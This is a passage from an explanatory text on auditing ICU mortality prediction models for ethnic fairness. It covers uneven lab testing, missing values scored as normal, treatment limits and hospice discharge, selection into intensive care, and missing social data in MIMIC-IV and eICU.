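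The effect on AUROC is harder to predict. Chang and colleagues show mathematically that undertesting creates no AUROC gap if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risks. When the mix differs, the result depends on which group is undertested. Under their simplifying assumptions, undertesting the lower-risk group still creates no gap.

An analyst can check for uneven testing by comparing testing rates among patients with similar severity scores. Correcting for it is harder, because the database has no result for a test that nobody ordered. Restricting the audit to tested patients removes the false negatives among untested patients, but the findings may apply only to the small share of patients whom doctors chose to test.

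Some evidence for ICU data is reassuring. In eICU, Velichkovska and colleagues could barely tell Black and white patients apart by how often staff measured their vital signs (AUROC 0.57). In BOLD, Matos and colleagues found no relevant differences between ethnic groups in how complete the other measurements were, although every patient there had already had an arterial blood test. Audits of deaths in hospital also avoid the labelling problem, because recording a death doesn't depend on whether staff ordered a test.

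### Missing results scored as normal

Missing tests affect the predictions in a mortality audit. SOFA-2 gives zero points to an organ system without a measurement, and most patients in the MIMIC-IV audit had no liver result. Suppose that 10% of patients in each group have a liver problem worth three points. If doctors test 60% of these patients in one group and 40% in the other, the average score will be 0.12 points too low in the first group and 0.18 too low in the second. The score would therefore predict slightly too few deaths in the group with fewer tests. These average errors are small, but each untested patient with the liver problem would score three points too low.

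Doctors may order the test mainly for patients who appear to have liver trouble. If so, few abnormal results are missing, and scoring untested patients as normal does little harm. An analyst can't confirm this from the records.

Trained models require a similar decision about how to fill in missing values. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) tested several ways of filling in missing laboratory results in MIMIC-III, using a simple model of short-term survival. The researchers compared AUROC between groups. They also compared the share of patients in each group whom the model would miss if a hospital could give priority care to 30% of patients. They present the results as evidence that the filling method can affect fairness in real data as well as in simulations. The length-of-stay audit by Kakadiaris is consistent with this, although the changes there came from only a handful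 of Black patients.

Analysts have more control over how missing values are filled than over unequal testing. They can repeat an audit with different filling methods and report whether the gap between groups changes. They can also tell the model whether each test was done, which is useful information, but a model that learns from doctors' ordering habits may do worse at a hospital where those habits differ. The people who compile the data generally leave the choice of filling method to users. Matos and colleagues, for example, left missing values in BOLD so that each researcher could decide how to fill them.

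### Death in hospital as the outcome

Hospitals rarely record a death incorrectly, but whether a dying patient dies in hospital depends partly on decisions about care. A patient or family may agree to limit treatment, for example by refusing resuscitation, and the patient may then die of something doctors could have treated. Other patients leave for a hospice and die there, and the hospital records them as survivors.

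Decisions to limit treatment raise the hospital death rate among patients with a given severity score, while decisions to move patients to a hospice lower it. If groups differ in how often they make either decision, an audit will find a calibration gap even if the model is equally good at judging how ill patients are in each group.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients in each group die within 90 days. Of those who die, 10 in group A and 4 in group B go to a hospice first. The hospital therefore records 20 deaths in group A and 26 in group B. A model that predicts 23 deaths in each group would appear to overestimate the risk in group A and underestimate it in group B.

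In eICU, Miller and colleagues found that limits on treatment were more common among white patients than Black patients. This difference could explain at most part of SOFA's overprediction for Black patients. With hospice discharge rates by ethnicity, we could tell whether those discharges partly cancel that effect.

eICU has the fields to investigate this. According to Pollard and colleagues, it records resuscitation status, end-of-life discussions and where patients went after discharge. An analyst could repeat an audit without the patients who had treatment limits, but should use only limits that were in place early in the stay. Doctors often discuss limits once a patient is clearly dying, so excluding everyone who ever had one would remove many of the deaths that the audit is meant to study.

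#### How MIMIC-IV's later deaths help

MIMIC-IV includes dates of death after discharge, which solves much of the hospice problem. An auditor can count all deaths within 90 days of ICU admission, wherever they happened, and check whether the ethnic gap is the same as for deaths in hospital. If the gap shrinks, differences in where patients die probably explain part of it. Counting later deaths doesn't correct for treatment limits, because patients with those limits die sooner wherever they are.

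The later deaths also give an audit more statistical power. When the MIMIC-IV team added them, the number of ICU patients with a date of death rose 2.9-fold. If deaths rose by the same factor in every group and the AUROC stayed the same, its confidence intervals would be about 40% narrower. But the AUROC would probably fall somewhat, because first-day measurements are less predictive of a death many months later.

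Johnson and colleagues collected the death records two years after the last discharge in the database, so reporting delays should matter little. Failed matches are a bigger concern. Records are matched by name and social security number, which is likely to work less well for people whose names staff spell inconsistently or who have no social security number. If failed matches are more common among Hispanic or Asian patients, their recorded death rates will be too low and a model will seem to overestimate their risk. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the model also seems to overestimate their risk of dying in hospital, since records of hospital deaths don't depend on matching.

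eICU has no equivalent, so an auditor can only check how many patients in each group went to a hospice and test how the gap changes if all of them count as deaths.

### Who reaches intensive care

ICU records describe only people who became ill enough to need intensive care, reached a hospital and received a bed. If access to ordinary care affects who those people are, that may explain why some groups survive more often than their severity scores predict.

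*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, from Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University, tested this idea with the Australian records mentioned earlier and with MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV analysis covered the first ICU stays of 34,204 white patients, 7.7% of whom died in hospital, and 4,640 Black patients, 6.9% of whom did. The researchers split the difference in death rates into three parts, which the table shows in percentage points. A positive number means the part makes deaths more common in the majority group.

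| | Australia, non-Indigenous minus Indigenous | MIMIC-IV, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex (and, in Australia, socioeconomic status) | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Diagnosis, chronic illness, severity and type of admission | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total difference | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Black patients in MIMIC-IV were younger, which lowered their risk of death. They also had more chronic illness and were more likely to be medical or non-elective admissions, which raised it. After accounting for these differences, their death rate was one percentage point lower than if they had been white. Each of these three parts has the same sign in both countries, although the total difference has opposite signs.

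#### Which results come from MIMIC-IV

The remaining advantage was strongest among medical patients in both countries. The researchers argue that it is unlikely to be biological, because it appears in two populations with very different ancestry and is not clear among surgical patients. They suggest that poor access to primary care brings more minority patients into the ICU with less severe, preventable conditions.

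Only the Australian data allowed a direct test of that suggestion. The Australian registry covers 98% of the country's ICUs, so the researchers could combine it with census figures to calculate each group's risk of admission. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter an ICU for a medical reason and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, a greater excess of admissions tended to go with a greater survival advantage (correlation 0.45, interval 0.22 to 0.68). Nobody can repeat this with MIMIC-IV, because the number of people who would go to Beth Israel Deaconess if they fell ill is unknown.

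The split in the table comes from MIMIC-IV. In the same database, Black patients who survived were more likely than white patients to return to the ICU, and this difference tended to be larger in the age and admission groups where Black patients had a larger survival advantage (correlation 0.81). This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. There were only 318 deaths among Black patients, an average of about 27 for each of the 12 combinations of age and admission group. MIMIC-IV also records only returns to the same hospital, so Black patients would seem to return more often if a larger share of them lived nearby.

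The study also did not identify which admissions were preventable. The part labelled "everything else" contains every influence the researchers did not measure, including the difference in treatment limits that Miller and colleagues found. It could also reflect bias in SOFA, if long-standing kidney disease inflates Black patients' scores. Preventable admissions are a plausible explanation for the American result, but the data do not rule out these alternatives.

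#### The effect on an audit

If the explanation is right, a model will predict too many deaths in the group with worse access to care. Suppose that some ICU patients have a reversible problem and a 5% risk of death, others have a 20% risk, and their first-day measurements look the same. If reversible problems account for 20% of the group with better access and 50% of the group with worse access, the groups' death rates are 17% and 12.5%. A model trained mostly on the first group would predict 17% for everyone, which is 36% too many deaths in the second.

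An audit would show this as poor calibration, and a reader might take it as a sign that the second group gets better care. The researchers warn against this interpretation because earlier disadvantage can produce a survival advantage.

Selection can also lead a model to predict too few deaths in one group. This would happen if doctors were slower to give that group's patients ICU beds, so that they arrived sicker than their measurements suggested.

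An analyst can check for part of this selection bias in MIMIC-IV, because it also includes people who came to the emergency department but were not admitted to the ICU. Comparing patients with similar vital signs would show whether one group was more likely to get an ICU bed. eICU has no such patients, and neither database includes people who stayed at home.

Researchers exclude more patients through their own rules. When Matos and colleagues kept only MIMIC patients with paired oxygen readings, they lost minority patients at a higher rate than white ones, probably because staff had ordered fewer arterial tests for them. Johnson and colleagues warn that linking MIMIC-IV to other collections can also skew the sample. The chest X-ray collection, for example, covers only patients who came through the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. An auditor should report how many patients of each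 ethnicity every exclusion removes.

Selection into the ICU is less of a problem when an audit only measures how well a model predicts. An ICU model is meant for ICU patients, so they are the right people to test it on, and if it overpredicts deaths among Black ICU patients, that error is real whatever its cause. Selection becomes a serious problem when someone uses a gap between groups to draw conclusions about care or biology.

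### Place and period

MIMIC-IV comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, a large teaching hospital whose patients, doctors and practices may differ from those elsewhere. Among patients in BOLD who died, the median time in the ICU was 8.9 days in MIMIC-IV but 3.2 days in eICU. A model trained on one database and tested on the other would therefore be predicting deaths at a different stage of illness. Audits of a single hospital can't show whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from local practice.

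Pollard and colleagues released eICU partly so that researchers could study more than one centre. But its hospitals all bought the same remote-monitoring service, which may affect care by alerting staff when a patient gets worse. The hospitals also differ greatly in ethnic mix, as Tan and colleagues showed, so differences between hospitals can explain part of a gap between ethnic groups.

The eICU patients left hospital in 2014 and 2015, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Changes in treatment since then may have helped some groups more than others, and an analyst cannot tell from these data whether a gap between groups has grown or shrunk. eICU also covers too short a time to show trends. An analyst can look for trends in MIMIC-IV by comparing its three-year periods, although each period has few deaths in the smaller ethnic groups.

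Statistical corrections cannot add patients from other places or years, so a hospital that wants to know whether a model treats its patients equally has to test the model on its own recent records. The public databases are still useful for finding problems to look for. For example, the causal study found the same pattern in both Boston and Australia.

### Missing social information

Neither database records income, education or housing. MIMIC-IV has insurance, language and marital status, while eICU has no insurance or language field. An auditor who finds a gap between Black and white patients therefore can't tell how much of it reflects poverty. An audit could also miss a model that works badly for poor patients of every ethnicity, because the data don't identify those patients.

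Insurance is a rough substitute for income in MIMIC-IV, and its categories depend on the version. Version 3.0 separated private insurance, self-payment and "no charge", which earlier versions had grouped together as "Other". An audit on an older version could therefore put a well-paid professional and an uninsured patient in the same group, which would hide any gap between them. Version 3.0 also identifies languages other than English, which earlier versions all marked with a question mark.

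In the Australian half of the causal study, the researchers accounted for socioeconomic status by matching patients' postcodes to an official index of advantage, which they could not do for MIMIC-IV. They argue that including socioeconomic status in the American analysis would increase Black patients' unexplained survival advantage, because poverty usually raises the risk of death. This is reasonable, but they could not test it with the American data.

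The omission of postcodes is partly deliberate. Johnson and colleagues say that sharing data must not compromise patients' privacy, and a postcode combined with an age, a diagnosis and a date of death could identify someone. The team could instead publish a broad index of neighbourhood deprivation, which would reveal much less and let auditors separate some of the effects of poverty from those of ethnicity.
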